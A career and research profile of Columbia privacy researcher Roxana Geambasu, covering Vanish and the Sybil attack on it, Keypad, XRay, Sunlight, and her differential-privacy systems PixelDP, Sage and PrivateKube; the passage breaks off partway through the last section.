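# Roxana Geambasu: career and research, from the University of Washington to Columbia

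## Doctoral work at the University of Washington: control over data held by others

Roxana Geambasu is a Romanian computer scientist who builds software systems that protect personal data. She is an associate professor at Columbia University in New York and describes her specialty as privacy architectures for the web, mobile devices and smart cities. Her doctoral research at the University of Washington in Seattle dealt with control over data stored on other people's computers. At Columbia, which she joined in 2011, she first built tools that trace how companies use personal data. She then worked on using differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person, to guarantee privacy in machine learning. More recently, she has worked on enforcing such limits in web browsers, where advertisers want to measure whether their adverts lead to purchases.

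Geambasu earned her first degree, in computer science and engineering, from the Polytechnic University of Bucharest in 2005, graduating as valedictorian. According to her CV, she arrived at Washington that September and received her master's degree in June 2007 and her PhD in August 2011. Her advisors were Henry Levy, Tadayoshi Kohno and Steven Gribble. Levy specializes in computer systems and Kohno in computer security, and her doctoral work draws on both fields. She spent the summer of 2007 as a research intern at Microsoft Research in California and the next summer as a software engineering intern at Google in Seattle. From 2009 to 2011 she held Google's PhD Fellowship in Cloud Computing, which Columbia Engineering's *Professor Roxana Geambasu Scores a Brilliant 10* describes as the first of its kind.

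### Data that stays behind

Geambasu chose a problem that arose as everyday computing moved onto other companies' machines. A person who sends an email through Hotmail or posts a photo on Facebook leaves copies with the service, in its backups and with intermediaries they may never have heard of. Because storage is cheap, these companies have little reason to delete anything. "We can hardly ever control the lifetime of our data," she said in University of Washington Magazine's *Researchers try a new approach to computer security*.

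In *Vanish* (2009), Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues give the example of Ann, who emails her friend Carla about a possible divorce. Neither woman needs the message once Carla has read it, but the email providers keep copies, and the lawyer for Ann's husband later obtains one by subpoena. Ordinary encryption may not help, because a court may also be able to make Ann hand over her key. A company could hold the key for her and promise to destroy it on a set date, but she would have to trust the company. Hushmail, an encrypted email service, had already given the US government the readable text of customers' messages.

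The four authors therefore wanted deletion that required no action from anyone and no trusted third party. The deletion also had to hold against an opponent who later obtained both an archived copy of the message and all of Ann's passwords. In return, they accepted that it would work only if Carla kept no readable copy and the opponent did not know which message to go after until it had expired.

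### How Vanish works

Vanish began as Geambasu's project for Kohno's computer security class. She built it with Kohno, Henry Levy and Amit Levy, a student unrelated to Henry. Their idea was to use an existing network that already lost data on its own. Kohno compared the approach to writing on the sand at low tide.

The network was a distributed hash table, a storage system spread over many independent computers, each of which holds the entries for part of an enormous range of index numbers. Anyone who knows an entry's index can fetch it. The team used the table run by Vuze, a file-sharing program with more than a million computers online in about 190 countries. Vuze computers delete entries when they are eight to nine hours old, and owners often switch their computers off or leave the network.

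When Ann writes a message, Vanish encrypts it with a random key. It then splits the key into shares using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. A threshold number of shares, chosen in advance, is enough to rebuild the key, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. Vanish then picks a second random number, the access key, and uses it to compute a list of indices scattered across the table. It stores one share at each index and erases its own copy of the encryption key. Ann sends Carla the encrypted text and the access key. Carla's copy of Vanish computes the same indices, fetches enough shares, rebuilds the encryption key and decrypts the text.

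Suppose Vanish splits the key into 20 shares, any 10 of which can reconstruct it. Six hours later, four shares have disappeared because the computers holding them have left the network. Carla can still read the message because 16 shares remain. By the ninth hour, the network has purged nearly all the shares. Perhaps three survive on computers with unusual settings, but that is too few to recover the key. The message and every archived copy became permanently unreadable when the eleventh share was lost, because they all depended on the same key.

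A high threshold makes the key harder to recover, for Carla as well as for a thief. In tests on the live Vuze network, Geambasu and colleagues found that a key stored whole at a single index disappeared too early in about 1% of cases and lasted well past eight hours in about 5%. With 50 shares and a threshold of 45, which the team recommended, both failure rates fell below 0.1%. A threshold of 99 out of 100 was too strict, because losing two shares destroyed the key, and messages lasted only about four hours.

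They built a Firefox plug-in that could encrypt text in Gmail, Facebook or Google Docs without any change to those services. Storing 50 shares took about half a minute, but the program hid this delay by preparing keys in advance.

### The Sybil attack

An attacker who copied shares before they expired could keep them indefinitely. The obvious way to do that on a public network is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent participants. Vuze let any computer join and store other people's entries, so an attacker running enough fake participants would eventually receive most of the entries passing through the network.

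Geambasu and colleagues had considered this. They ran a private copy of the Vuze network with 8,000 nodes, or participants, and found that an attacker needed to control about 820 of them to read a quarter of all messages at the recommended setting. For a network of a million nodes, they estimated that an attacker would need 87,000 fake participants running around the clock. They put the cost of renting the computing from Amazon at over $860,000 a year, too much for anyone hoping to read a private person's old email.

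In September 2009 two groups, one at Michigan and Princeton and the other at Texas, announced that they had independently broken Vanish. They then wrote up their results together. In *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs*, Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues showed that an attacker could move fake participants around the network instead of occupying every position at once. Vuze computers copied each entry to 20 neighbours every half hour, and sent their entries immediately to any new neighbour. A fake participant could therefore join, collect nearly everything stored nearby within three minutes, and move to another position. Moving was easy because Vuze computed a participant's position from its internet address and port number, and one address has 65,535 ports. Each fake participant could occupy 160 positions over the eight-hour life of a message.

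Their simpler program added 268 lines of code to the standard Vuze software. Running on ten small rented machines, it caught 957 of the 1,040 shares the researchers had planted, or 92%, and that was enough to decrypt all 104 of their test messages. The gap between 92% and 100% comes from the threshold. If an attacker catches each share with probability $p$, the chance of reading a message that needs $k$ of $n$ shares is

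$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

At the plug-in's default setting, which requires 7 of 10 shares to read a message, an attacker who catches half the shares can read about 17% of messages, and one who catches 92% can read more than 99%. The proportion rises more steeply at the stricter setting of 45 out of 50, where raising the catch from 86% to 93% of shares increases the proportion of readable messages from a quarter to nine tenths.

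A second program, written from scratch to save memory and bandwidth, caught more than 99% of planted shares in its two larger trials. Wolchok and colleagues calculated from these trials that reading 99% of messages would cost $5,900 a year at the default setting and $9,000 at the recommended one. Reading a quarter of messages at the recommended setting, which is the fair comparison with the Vanish estimate of $860,000, would cost about $4,850.

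Vanish's encryption and secret sharing held, but the estimate of an attacker's costs, on which its security largely depended, was wrong. In ordinary cryptography, breaking a system takes so much more work than using it that a hundredfold error hardly matters. Vanish's safety margin was a sum of money, which the team had calculated from experiments with the standard, memory-hungry Vuze software on a small private network. Wolchok and colleagues also worried that people who had downloaded Vanish after wide press coverage might write more freely, or delete less, because they trusted it. Geambasu had told the university's magazine that the program was a research prototype and that people should not rely on it for perfect security.

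### The reply

She called the attack "very exciting" in University of Washington Magazine, but also "a little bit stressful" because she now had to come up with defences. One defence, a new version of Vanish released the same month, split each key between Vuze and OpenDHT, a smaller network with restricted membership. Wolchok and colleagues were not persuaded, because OpenDHT ran on about 200 research machines under a single maintainer, who in effect became the trusted third party that Vanish was meant to avoid.

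The more substantial reply was to change Vuze itself. The University of Washington project page credits the work to a collaboration with Paul Gardner of Vuze, and Geambasu (2011) describes the changes in *Regaining Control over Cloud and Mobile Data*. Computers stopped sending their entries to every newcomer. They made further copies only when at least four hours had passed and the number of copies had fallen below a threshold, which the team set at five instead of 20. Measurements showed that reliability required far less copying than before. A separate rule limited the positions one party could occupy to five per internet address, and to 50 or 2,500 for progressively larger blocks of neighbouring addresses. The team calculated that this limit would shrink the network by about 15%.

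The original attack had needed fewer than 500 fake participants at a time to read a quarter of messages. With the reduced copying alone, tests on the live network indicated that an attacker would need about 50,000, running continuously, for even a one-in-a-thousand chance of reading any given message. That is at least a hundredfold improvement, which matches the "two orders of magnitude" that Geambasu and Levy reported in 2010 in *Increasing Data Privacy with Self-Destructing Data*. The dissertation claims a thousandfold improvement for both defences together, but the last factor of ten is a projection from records of who was using the network. The limit on positions was already in the Vuze software but had not yet been switched on, because it would have blocked the team's own attack experiments.

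Geambasu wrote that Vuze would need defences against the other known attacks on such networks before Vanish could be considered secure. She also tried replacing the network with ordinary web servers, which would hold key shares using a small add-on. Servers seldom go offline and don't need to copy shares to one another, so this design removes the leak that the attackers had used. In a trial on 462 machines around the world, she settled on 30 shares with a threshold of 27, and calculated that someone controlling 80% of the servers would still read only about 15% of messages. The design depended on volunteers to install the add-on.

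### Comet and Keypad

Getting the defences into Vuze had taken months, although the changes were simple, and Comet (2010) was a response to that experience. It is a distributed hash table in which each stored object can carry a small program along with its data. The program can decide how many copies of the object to keep, when to delete it and who may read it, and it can log who has asked for it. The computer holding the object confines the program so that it cannot do damage. On such a network, the Vanish team could have reduced the copying of key shares by writing a few rules into the shares, without persuading a company to change software for a million users. Comet gives people more control over storage they already trust, but it assumes that the computers follow the rules and does not protect against a dishonest host.

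Keypad (2011) is designed for stolen laptops and lost USB sticks, where encryption can fail without anyone noticing, for instance when the password is on a sticky note in the same bag. It encrypts each file with its own key and keeps the keys on a remote server. To open a file, the laptop must request its key, and the server records the request before it answers. Even a thief with the right password therefore leaves a record of the files opened, and once the owner reports the theft, the server refuses all further requests. To reduce delays, the laptop holds recently used keys for a short time, and the owner has to assume that the thief could read those files unrecorded. With keys held for 100 seconds, a twelve-day record of one author's use gave an average of 38 such files at any moment. Compiling a large program took about 3% longer than on an ordinary encrypted file system over an office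 network, and 2.7 times as long over a simulated slow mobile connection. The log can list files that the thief never opened, because the laptop sometimes fetches keys in advance, but it should include every file the thief did open, except those whose keys were already on the laptop when it was stolen.

### The dissertation and its honours

The dissertation brings together Vanish, Comet, Keypad and an earlier system, Menagerie (2008), which gave users a single view of files scattered over many web services. Geambasu connects most of them through what she calls self-managing data, meaning that the rules for handling a piece of data travel with it and do not depend on the goodwill of whoever stores it. The link is closest between Keypad and Vanish. Both encrypt the data and keep the key somewhere else, for purposes beyond secrecy. Vanish deletes data by making the key disappear, while Keypad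 creates a record whenever a key is requested. Both systems also move the weak point to the place where the keys are kept. Keypad trusts its servers, whereas Vanish was carefully designed to avoid that assumption.

Geambasu filed her dissertation as *Regaining Control over Cloud and Mobile Data*. Her CV uses that title in the list of publications, but gives it as "Empowering Users with Control over Cloud and Mobile Data" in the education section. The dissertation won the William Chan Memorial Dissertation Award in 2011 and, in 2013, an honourable mention for the first Dennis M. Ritchie Dissertation Award, given by the operating systems group of the Association for Computing Machinery.

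Two of the papers behind it also won prizes. Keypad won a Best Paper award at the European Conference on Computer Systems in 2011, and Vanish won an award at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2009. The CV lists the Vanish prize as a Best Paper award, but Geambasu and Levy, in their 2010 slides, and Wolchok and colleagues, in a footnote to the paper that broke the system, call it the Outstanding Student Paper award.

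## The move to Columbia: a research group, its honours and its study of how companies use personal data

Geambasu started at Columbia as an instructor in July 2011, a month before she completed her doctorate. According to her CV, she became an assistant professor in July 2012 and an associate professor in January 2016, and received tenure in January 2020. In 2026 she is still an associate professor there. She spent most of 2021 as a visiting researcher at Google, and since January 2024 she has worked for Meta as a contingent worker.

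### Students and teaching

Her first three doctoral students arrived in 2013. Mathias Lécuyer worked on the group's tools for tracing personal data and later on differential privacy. He finished in 2019, went to Microsoft Research as a postdoctoral researcher, and became an assistant professor at the University of British Columbia in 2021. Riley Spahn also finished in 2019, with a dissertation on protecting data in mobile devices and machine learning systems, and joined Google. Vaggelis Atlidakis wrote his dissertation on finding bugs in cloud services by fuzzing, which means sending a program large numbers of unusual requests. He went to Brown University as a postdoctoral researcher in 2020. Pierre Tholoniat, who works on privacy budgets, started in 2019, and Peihan Liu started in 2024. Both were still her students in spring 2025.

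Geambasu developed Columbia's courses on distributed systems, in which many computers work together as one. The undergraduate course covers problems such as how computers reach agreement when some of them fail. It had 16 students in autumn 2012 and 198 in autumn 2020. She also created Private Systems, a graduate seminar on the legal and ethical duties of people who look after user data, and on the technologies that can help them. Three students took it in 2020 and 29 in 2025. In 2023 she co-chaired the committee that selects papers for OSDI, a leading conference on operating systems. She had already published Comet there, as well as two of the Columbia group's early systems, CleanOS and Pebbles.

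### CleanOS and Pebbles

CleanOS (2012), like the earlier Keypad, dealt with stolen devices. Phones keep passwords and messages in memory long after an app has finished with them, so a thief may find much more than the owner was using when the phone was stolen. CleanOS is a modified Android that tracks sensitive data, encrypts it when the app stops using it, and moves the key to a remote server.

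Pebbles (2014) addresses a mismatch between how people think of data and how operating systems handle it. To a user, an email is one item, but an app may store it across several database tables and attachment files. Pebbles uses the links between these pieces to identify which belong together, without any change to the app. Another program can then hide the whole email or check that the app deleted all of it.

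The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supported this work with a CAREER award, its grant for promising junior faculty. The award provided Geambasu with $499,999 from 2014 to 2019 for "New Operating Systems Abstractions for Responsible Data Management".

### XRay: which email triggered this advert?

Tools that protect data usually have drawbacks for their users. A person who encrypts all her email can't easily search it, and one who blocks all adverts loses the useful ones. In *XRay*, Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues (2014) argued that people should at least be able to learn who handles their data, and for what purpose, when protecting it is too much trouble. Existing programs could show data leaving a phone or browser, but not which email or purchase a company then used to choose an advert. Geambasu and Augustin Chaintreau, another assistant professor at Columbia, led the work. It belongs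 to a field called web transparency, in which researchers measure from outside which personal data a web service uses to choose what it shows a person.

XRay sets up test accounts, which the team called shadow accounts, and puts a different selection of the user's emails in each. It then compares the adverts that the accounts receive. Suppose a user has three emails, about a holiday, about feeling depressed and about buying a car. XRay spreads copies over six accounts and looks for an advert for shamanic healing:

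| Account | Emails in the account | Advert appeared? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | holiday, depression | yes |
| 2 | depression, car | yes |
| 3 | holiday, car | no |
| 4 | depression | no |
| 5 | holiday | no |
| 6 | car | no |

Only the depression email is in both accounts that received the advert. Account 4 also holds it but did not receive the advert. Such gaps are common, because Gmail rarely showed an advert to every account that qualified, so XRay works with probabilities. Let $p_{in}$ be the chance that an account holding the triggering email receives the advert, and $p_{out}$ the smaller chance that an account without it does. If a given email is the trigger, the probability of the observed pattern is

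$$p_{in}^{a}\,(1-p_{in})^{b}\,p_{out}^{c}\,(1-p_{out})^{d}.$$

Here $a$ accounts with the email received the advert and $b$ did not, while $c$ accounts without the email received it and $d$ did not. XRay starts with guesses of 0.7 for $p_{in}$ and 0.01 for $p_{out}$. The depression email then scores $0.7^2 \times 0.3 \times 0.99^3$, or about 0.14, and the other two emails score about 0.0006 each. The advert may also be unrelated to any of the emails. For this case, XRay starts with a guess that each account has a 0.1 chance of receiving the advert, which gives a score of about 0.007. If all four explanations are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the depression email is the cause is about 95%. XRay does this for every advert, uses the results to improve its three guesses, and repeats until they settle.

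A separate calculation counts how often an advert appears beside each email when the user opens it, and XRay averages the two scores.

Testing every combination of emails would take eight accounts for three emails and over a million for 20. XRay needs far fewer because it assigns emails to accounts at random. If each email has an even chance of going into each account, and ten accounts receive an advert, an unrelated email has a one in 1,024 chance of being in all ten. An eleventh account receiving the advert halves that chance, which offsets a doubling of the number of emails. Lécuyer and colleagues proved that the number of accounts needed grows with the logarithm of the number of emails, provided that each advert depends on only a few emails and appears more often in accounts that hold them. In their Gmail tests, the number of accounts rose from 8 for two emails to 21 for 51 emails.

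They measured accuracy by recall, the share of targeted adverts that XRay found, and precision, the share of its findings that were correct. Both were at least 80% in the main tests. In one Gmail test with 20 emails, people judged 121 of 193 adverts to be targeted, and XRay found 109 of those. The Gmail figures depend on such judgements, made mostly by project members, because Google did not reveal the right answers. Amazon and YouTube explained their recommendations, so the team could check XRay's results more reliably. On those sites, XRay exceeded 90% on both measures with 20 products or videos. The team also bought four Gmail adverts, aimed at words such as "falconry" and "steampunk", and XRay matched all four to the right emails.

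Real mailboxes are harder to analyse because several emails may concern the same subject. If every account contains some email about a Caribbean holiday, adverts for cruises will appear everywhere and look untargeted. XRay therefore keeps emails that attract similar adverts together in the same accounts. On Amazon, with three similar products in each of six categories, this raised recall from 30% to 93%.

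The team then wrote emails on sensitive subjects. An advert for shamanic healing over the phone appeared 117 times across 16 accounts, always beside the email about depression. An email about debt attracted offers of credit cards and car test drives. A person who clicks on such an advert may reveal more than she realizes. Lécuyer and colleagues suggested that an insurer could aim one advert at emails about cancer and another at emails about youth, link each to a different web address, and quote higher prices to people who arrived through the first, though they did not find an insurer doing this.

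### Sunlight: how sure is each finding?

XRay was accurate on average, but it did not measure how far an investigator could trust any single finding, which matters when a finding might start an inquiry into a company. In MIT Technology Review's *Probing the Dark Side of Google's Ad-Targeting System* (2015), Geambasu called XRay's results only suggestive because "these examples could be rare exceptions".

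The difficulty grows with the number of adverts. Researchers usually calculate how likely a pattern at least this strong would be if the email and the advert were unrelated, and generally accept a finding when this probability, the p-value, is below 5%. From one day of Gmail data, the group's next system generated 928 hypotheses about which emails triggered which adverts. If all of them were wrong, about 46 would still be expected to pass a 5% test by chance.

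Daniel Hsu, a machine-learning researcher at Columbia, joined Geambasu and Chaintreau to solve this. *Sunlight* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2015) divides the test accounts into two sets. It uses the first to form simple hypotheses, such as "this advert goes to accounts with email A or email B", and the second to test them, so a coincidence in the first set can't count as evidence for the hypothesis it suggested. Because the team places emails at random with a known probability, it can calculate each p-value exactly. In the Gmail experiment, each email had a one-in-five chance of going into each account. If an advert appeared in ten accounts of the second set and all ten held a particular email, the p-value would be $0.2^{10}$, about one in ten million.

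Sunlight then raises the p-values to allow for the number of hypotheses. Its standard correction is designed so that, on average, no more than 5% of the findings it accepts are false. This makes rare adverts almost impossible to confirm. An advert that appears in only three accounts of the second set cannot have a p-value below 0.008, which is unlikely to remain significant after the correction in a large experiment.

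The correction also penalizes a method that makes many poor guesses. On the same day of Gmail data, one of XRay's methods produced 3,282 hypotheses, of which 836 had p-values below 5%, compared with 486 for Sunlight's method. After the strictest correction, Sunlight's method had 80% more findings left. On the older Amazon and YouTube data, all of Sunlight's findings were correct, compared with 81% of XRay's on Amazon and 93% on YouTube. But Sunlight missed more cases of targeting. Its recall was 46% on Amazon and 52% on YouTube, compared with 78% and 68% for XRay. Lécuyer and colleagues preferred missing some cases of targeting to sending investigators after false ones.

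### Gmail adverts and Google's policy

From October 8 to November 10, 2014, the team ran Sunlight on 119 Gmail accounts and more than 300 emails. The team collected 19,543 different adverts and classified 2,890 of them, or 15%, as targeted. Users would have had trouble working out why they saw many of these adverts. On one day the team studied closely, half of the targeted adverts appeared beside emails other than the ones they targeted at least 48% of the time.

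Google stated on a Gmail help page at the time that it would not target adverts using sensitive information, such as race, religion, sexual orientation, health or "sensitive financial categories". Sunlight found adverts targeted at emails in all these categories. According to Columbia's announcement, *New tool expands tracking of personal data on the Web* (2015), the word "unemployed" in a subject line triggered an advert for easy car finance, and "Jewish" triggered one for a free ancestor search. "Depressed" triggered an advert for a service that finds cheating spouses.

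Because the emails were assigned at random, these results are good evidence that the emails caused the adverts, but they do not show who was responsible. An advertiser may have chosen the word, or Google's software may have learned from earlier clicks that people who write it respond to a certain advert. Lécuyer and colleagues said that they could not show intent, and that companies may not know how their own systems produce such results. They also described the apparent violations as needles in a haystack. Several sensitive topics, including fatal diseases, attracted no targeted adverts. Artificial accounts may also not receive the same adverts as real people. Still, Google promised on its help page not to target adverts on these subjects, and an automated choice would break that promise as much as a deliberate one.

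A second experiment used artificial browsing histories on ordinary websites. The team classified 931 of 19,807 adverts, about 5%, as targeted. They linked one, for a shop selling bongs, to visits to the cannabis magazine *High Times*. It came through a Google advertising domain, although Google banned adverts for products marketed as aids to recreational drug use.

Columbia's announcement includes no reply from Google. A few months earlier, a Google spokeswoman had responded to similar findings from AdFisher, a tool built at Carnegie Mellon University and the International Computer Science Institute. She told MIT Technology Review that Google had policies on which interest-based adverts it allowed, and that users could opt out of such adverts. The Gmail experiment had ended almost a year before the results came out, when Google abruptly withdrew the adverts the team was studying. The team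 did not test the replacement adverts, which appeared in Gmail's promotions tab.

Google did not decide until June 2017 to stop using the contents of emails to personalize Gmail adverts. A commentary in Fortune (2017) attributed the decision to business customers worried about their correspondence, not to consumer protest. The technology writer Jared Newman notes that Google's privacy policy now rules out personalized adverts based on the content of Gmail, Drive or Photos. None of this shows that Sunlight changed Google's practice.

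The tool was meant for regulators, consumer groups and journalists. Geambasu spoke about the work at the US Federal Trade Commission in 2015, with one of the commissioners in the audience, and at its PrivacyCon conference the next year. A further NSF grant of about $1.59 million, from 2015 to 2019, paid for her and Chaintreau to develop web transparency at a larger scale.

### FairTest

XRay and Sunlight examine a company's service from outside, while FairTest (2017), by Florian Tramèr, Atlidakis, Geambasu and colleagues, is for developers who want to check their own. It searches for unwarranted associations, which are strong links, without an acceptable explanation, between an application's results and a protected trait such as race or age. Suppose an online shop offers discounts to customers who live near a competitor. If competitors tend to open in wealthy districts, poorer customers will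 pay more, even though the shop never asks about income. The developer gives FairTest customer records with the price each customer received, and FairTest measures the link between income and price. It also divides customers into smaller groups, such as by location or age, and looks for those in which the link is strongest, because an overall average can hide serious unfairness to a few. Like Sunlight, it tests what it finds on separate data and corrects for the number of tests. The developer can also have it compare only customers who are alike in some legitimate respect, to see whether that accounts for the difference. The developer then judges whether any remaining difference is acceptable.

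### Honours

*Popular Science* named Geambasu one of its "Brilliant 10" young scientists in 2014. According to Columbia Engineering, the magazine cited her research that "teaches the cloud to forget personal data" (Vanish) and software that lets the public see where their information goes (XRay). In the magazine's profile, *The Brilliant Ten* (2014), she said she chooses projects by what "really, really annoys me". She told Columbia Engineering that her research "aims to forge a new, more privacy-conscious future", in which people understand the consequences of what they do online and developers build services with privacy in mind.

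The other awards recognized her research more broadly. Microsoft gave her a $200,000 Faculty Fellowship in 2014, after she spoke on "Increasing Privacy in a Data-Driven World" in the final round. The University of Washington's Center of Academic Excellence gave her an early career award in cybersecurity in 2015. In 2016 she received a Sloan Fellowship, a grant for early-career scientists, which provided $55,000 over two years for a project called "Privacy in a Data-Driven World".

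## Differential privacy for machine learning: work with Lécuyer, Hsu and Jana

XRay and Sunlight could detect a questionable use of personal data only after it had happened. From 2017, Geambasu's group worked on limiting in advance what a company's machine-learning systems can reveal. A messaging service shows a message only to the people in the conversation, but it may also train an autocomplete model on everyone's messages and install that model on millions of phones. In *Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform*, Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues (2019) called this a "dangerous double standard", because models can memorize their training data. Researchers have found that language models trained on emails can encode credit card and social security numbers from those emails.

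*Pyramid* (2017), an early attempt at a remedy, summarizes old records as counts so that a company can lock away most of the raw data and still train models on the summaries. In tests on three applications, its models performed nearly as well as the best available ones while training on less than 1% of the raw data.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Summary statistics can also reveal information about individuals. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Budget Scheduling*, give the example of two average salaries, one for everybody in a dataset and one for everybody except person 1234. Neither average alone reveals anyone's salary, but someone who has both and knows how many people are in the dataset can calculate person 1234's salary.

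Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each result. A randomized computation $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$P(A(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(A(D') \in S) + \delta.$$

Epsilon is the privacy loss. If it is 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. At 1 the factor is 2.7, and at 10 it is about 22,000. Delta is an allowance for cases where this limit fails, and should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

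The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest change that one record could make to the result. Adding a person to a dataset changes a count by at most one, so a count needs noise with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$. At an epsilon of 0.1, the published count is off by 10 on average, which hardly matters for a count of 100,000 people but makes a count of 20 too inaccurate to be useful.

Each further result reveals a little more. In the simplest accounting, the losses add up, so ten results with a loss of 0.1 each give a total loss of 1. A company sets a privacy budget, the total loss it will allow, and refuses further queries once the losses reach that limit. Researchers disagree about how large a budget is acceptable. In *Turbo*, Kostopoulou, Tholoniat and colleagues (2023) call 0.1 ideal and 1 acceptable, and note that many regard larger values as meaningless, although they ran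 their tests with a budget of 10.

### PixelDP: certified predictions

Lécuyer, Geambasu and Daniel Hsu had worked together on Sunlight. With Atlidakis and Suman Jana, also at Columbia, they first applied this definition to a problem unrelated to privacy. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. In the classic example, a small sticker makes a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a yield sign. Most defences had been tested only against known attacks, and new attacks soon broke them.

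In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lécuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) noticed that the mathematics of differential privacy still works if the database is an image and its records are the pixels. Their system, PixelDP, adds a layer of random noise to the neural network, usually near the start. The noise makes the network's score for each label vary between runs, so PixelDP runs the network many times on the same image and averages the scores. If the noise is large enough for attacks of a chosen size, no such attack can change an average score by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, ignoring delta.

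The worst attack would lower the top label's score and raise the runner-up's by the full factor. PixelDP therefore certifies a prediction when

$$\text{lower bound of top score} > e^{2\varepsilon} \times \text{upper bound of runner-up} + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta.$$

The bounds allow for the error from averaging a limited number of runs. Suppose that delta is zero, the top label scores at least 0.7 and no other label scores more than 0.3. At an epsilon of 0.3, the right-hand side is $0.3 \times e^{0.6}$, or about 0.55, so PixelDP certifies the prediction. At 0.5 it is about 0.82, which is too high to certify, and the cut-off is an epsilon of about 0.42. With the noise held fixed, epsilon grows in proportion to the size of the attack, so if 0.3 corresponds to attacks of size 0.1, this prediction is certified against attacks up to a size of about 0.14.

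The team tested PixelDP on two collections of digits (MNIST and SVHN), two of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes. No earlier defence with a guarantee had worked at ImageNet's scale. In their 2019 results, 59% of predictions on ImageNet's test images were both correct and certified against attacks smaller than 0.09. An attack's size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. An attack of 0.09 could change a single value by 9% of its range, or many values by much less, which is a far smaller change than a sticker on a stop sign would make.

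The noise lowered ordinary accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5% to 68.3%. Certifying a prediction typically required 300 runs of the network, which together took 42 times as long as a single run. The team avoided retraining Google's large Inception network by training a small separate network to place in front of it. This small network adds the noise and then cleans up the image. In 2019, Google gave Geambasu an $88,959 research award for the PixelDP work.

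The same year, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed that the guarantee had been needlessly weak. They called the technique randomized smoothing, because their proof no longer used differential privacy. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy of the image the top label, $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. No attack smaller than

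$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the prediction, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a distance along the bell curve. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone. For probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, $R$ is about $0.52\sigma$. PixelDP's rule, applied to the same figures and the same kind of noise, gives at most about $0.135\sigma$, roughly a quarter as far. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of predictions against attacks of up to 0.5.

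Researchers are still developing smoothing. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), the most accurate recent versions remove the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of program that generates pictures, before an ordinary classifier labels the image. PixelDP's small clean-up network did a similar job. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) brings back differential privacy to account for the steps that guide the diffusion model.

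The main objections are the amount of computation and the lack of certainty. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs, and there is a small chance, usually kept below 0.1%, of certifying an image that an attacker could exploit. *LipNeXt* presents a rival design that avoids this risk and works in networks with a billion parameters.

### Sage: a budget for each block of data

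Geambasu built Sage with Lécuyer, Spahn, Hsu and Kiran Vodrahalli to protect the people whose data trains a model, which PixelDP does not do. By 2019 researchers had made differentially private versions of most popular learning algorithms, but each version handled one model at a time. A company trains many models on the same stream of data and retrains them as new data arrives. If every model draws on one privacy budget for the whole stream, the budget soon runs out, and the company has to stop training even on data it has yet to collect.

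Sage divides the stream into blocks, such as one for each day, and gives each block its own budget. A model uses up budget only in the blocks it trains on. Suppose each block has a budget of 1. Model A trains on Monday's and Tuesday's data with an epsilon of 0.6, and model B on Tuesday's and Wednesday's with 0.4:

| Block | Used by model A | Used by model B | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
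| Tuesday | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Sage retires Tuesday's block. The other two blocks can still contribute to new models, and Thursday's will arrive with a full budget. With a single budget of 1 for the whole stream, the two models would have used it all. Lécuyer and colleagues proved that the loss for the whole stream is the largest loss in any one block, in this case 1, because each record belongs to a single block and a model that never used that block reveals nothing about the record.

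Sage pools the blocks and adds noise once. Training separately on each block and combining the results would also keep the accounts apart, but each block would need its own noise. Sage starts each model with a small budget and, if the model fails its quality test, doubles either the budget or the amount of data. The test has to allow for noise. When the team used the standard test in Google's TensorFlow-Extended platform on private models, 38% of the accepted models for predicting taxi journey times missed their targets on fresh data, as did 25% of those for predicting clicks on adverts. Sage's test reduced both figures to about 0.5% or less, but needed more data to accept a model.

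The team simulated a company's workload with 37 million New York taxi rides and 45 million advert impressions, and allowed a total epsilon of 1. When new models arrived more often than one every two hours, they took more than three days on average to reach their targets under the older accounting methods. Sage handled more than 15 new models a day and released them within a day.

The privacy guarantee in these tests covered single events, such as one taxi ride or one click. It does not hide the pattern left by someone who clicks on health adverts every day. Sage could instead put each user's data in its own block, but then only new users would add to the privacy budget, and an established company may not attract enough of them.

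### Sharing out a budget that does not renew

Geambasu's next three systems, built with Asaf Cidon of Columbia, Lécuyer, Tholoniat and others, address how to share one privacy budget among several analysts or models. PrivateKube (2021) adds privacy to Kubernetes, a widely used program that assigns jobs to the computers in a data centre. Unlike a processor, which is free again when a job ends, privacy budget cannot be reused, so the usual rules for sharing do not work. PrivateKube releases the budget gradually and serves small requests first. In one test with a single block, three quarters of the jobs each requested 1% of the budget and the rest requested 10%. Serving them in order of arrival satisfied 28 jobs, because early large requests took most of the budget. PrivateKube's rule satisfied up to 100, though with some delay.

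PrivateKube can also protect everything a user contributes, which Sage's tests had not covered, but fewer jobs can then run. In a trial with Amazon reviews, Luo and colleagues could run about 13,800 jobs when they protected single reviews and 6,700 when they protected all of a user's reviews, with a privacy budget of 10 per block in both cases.

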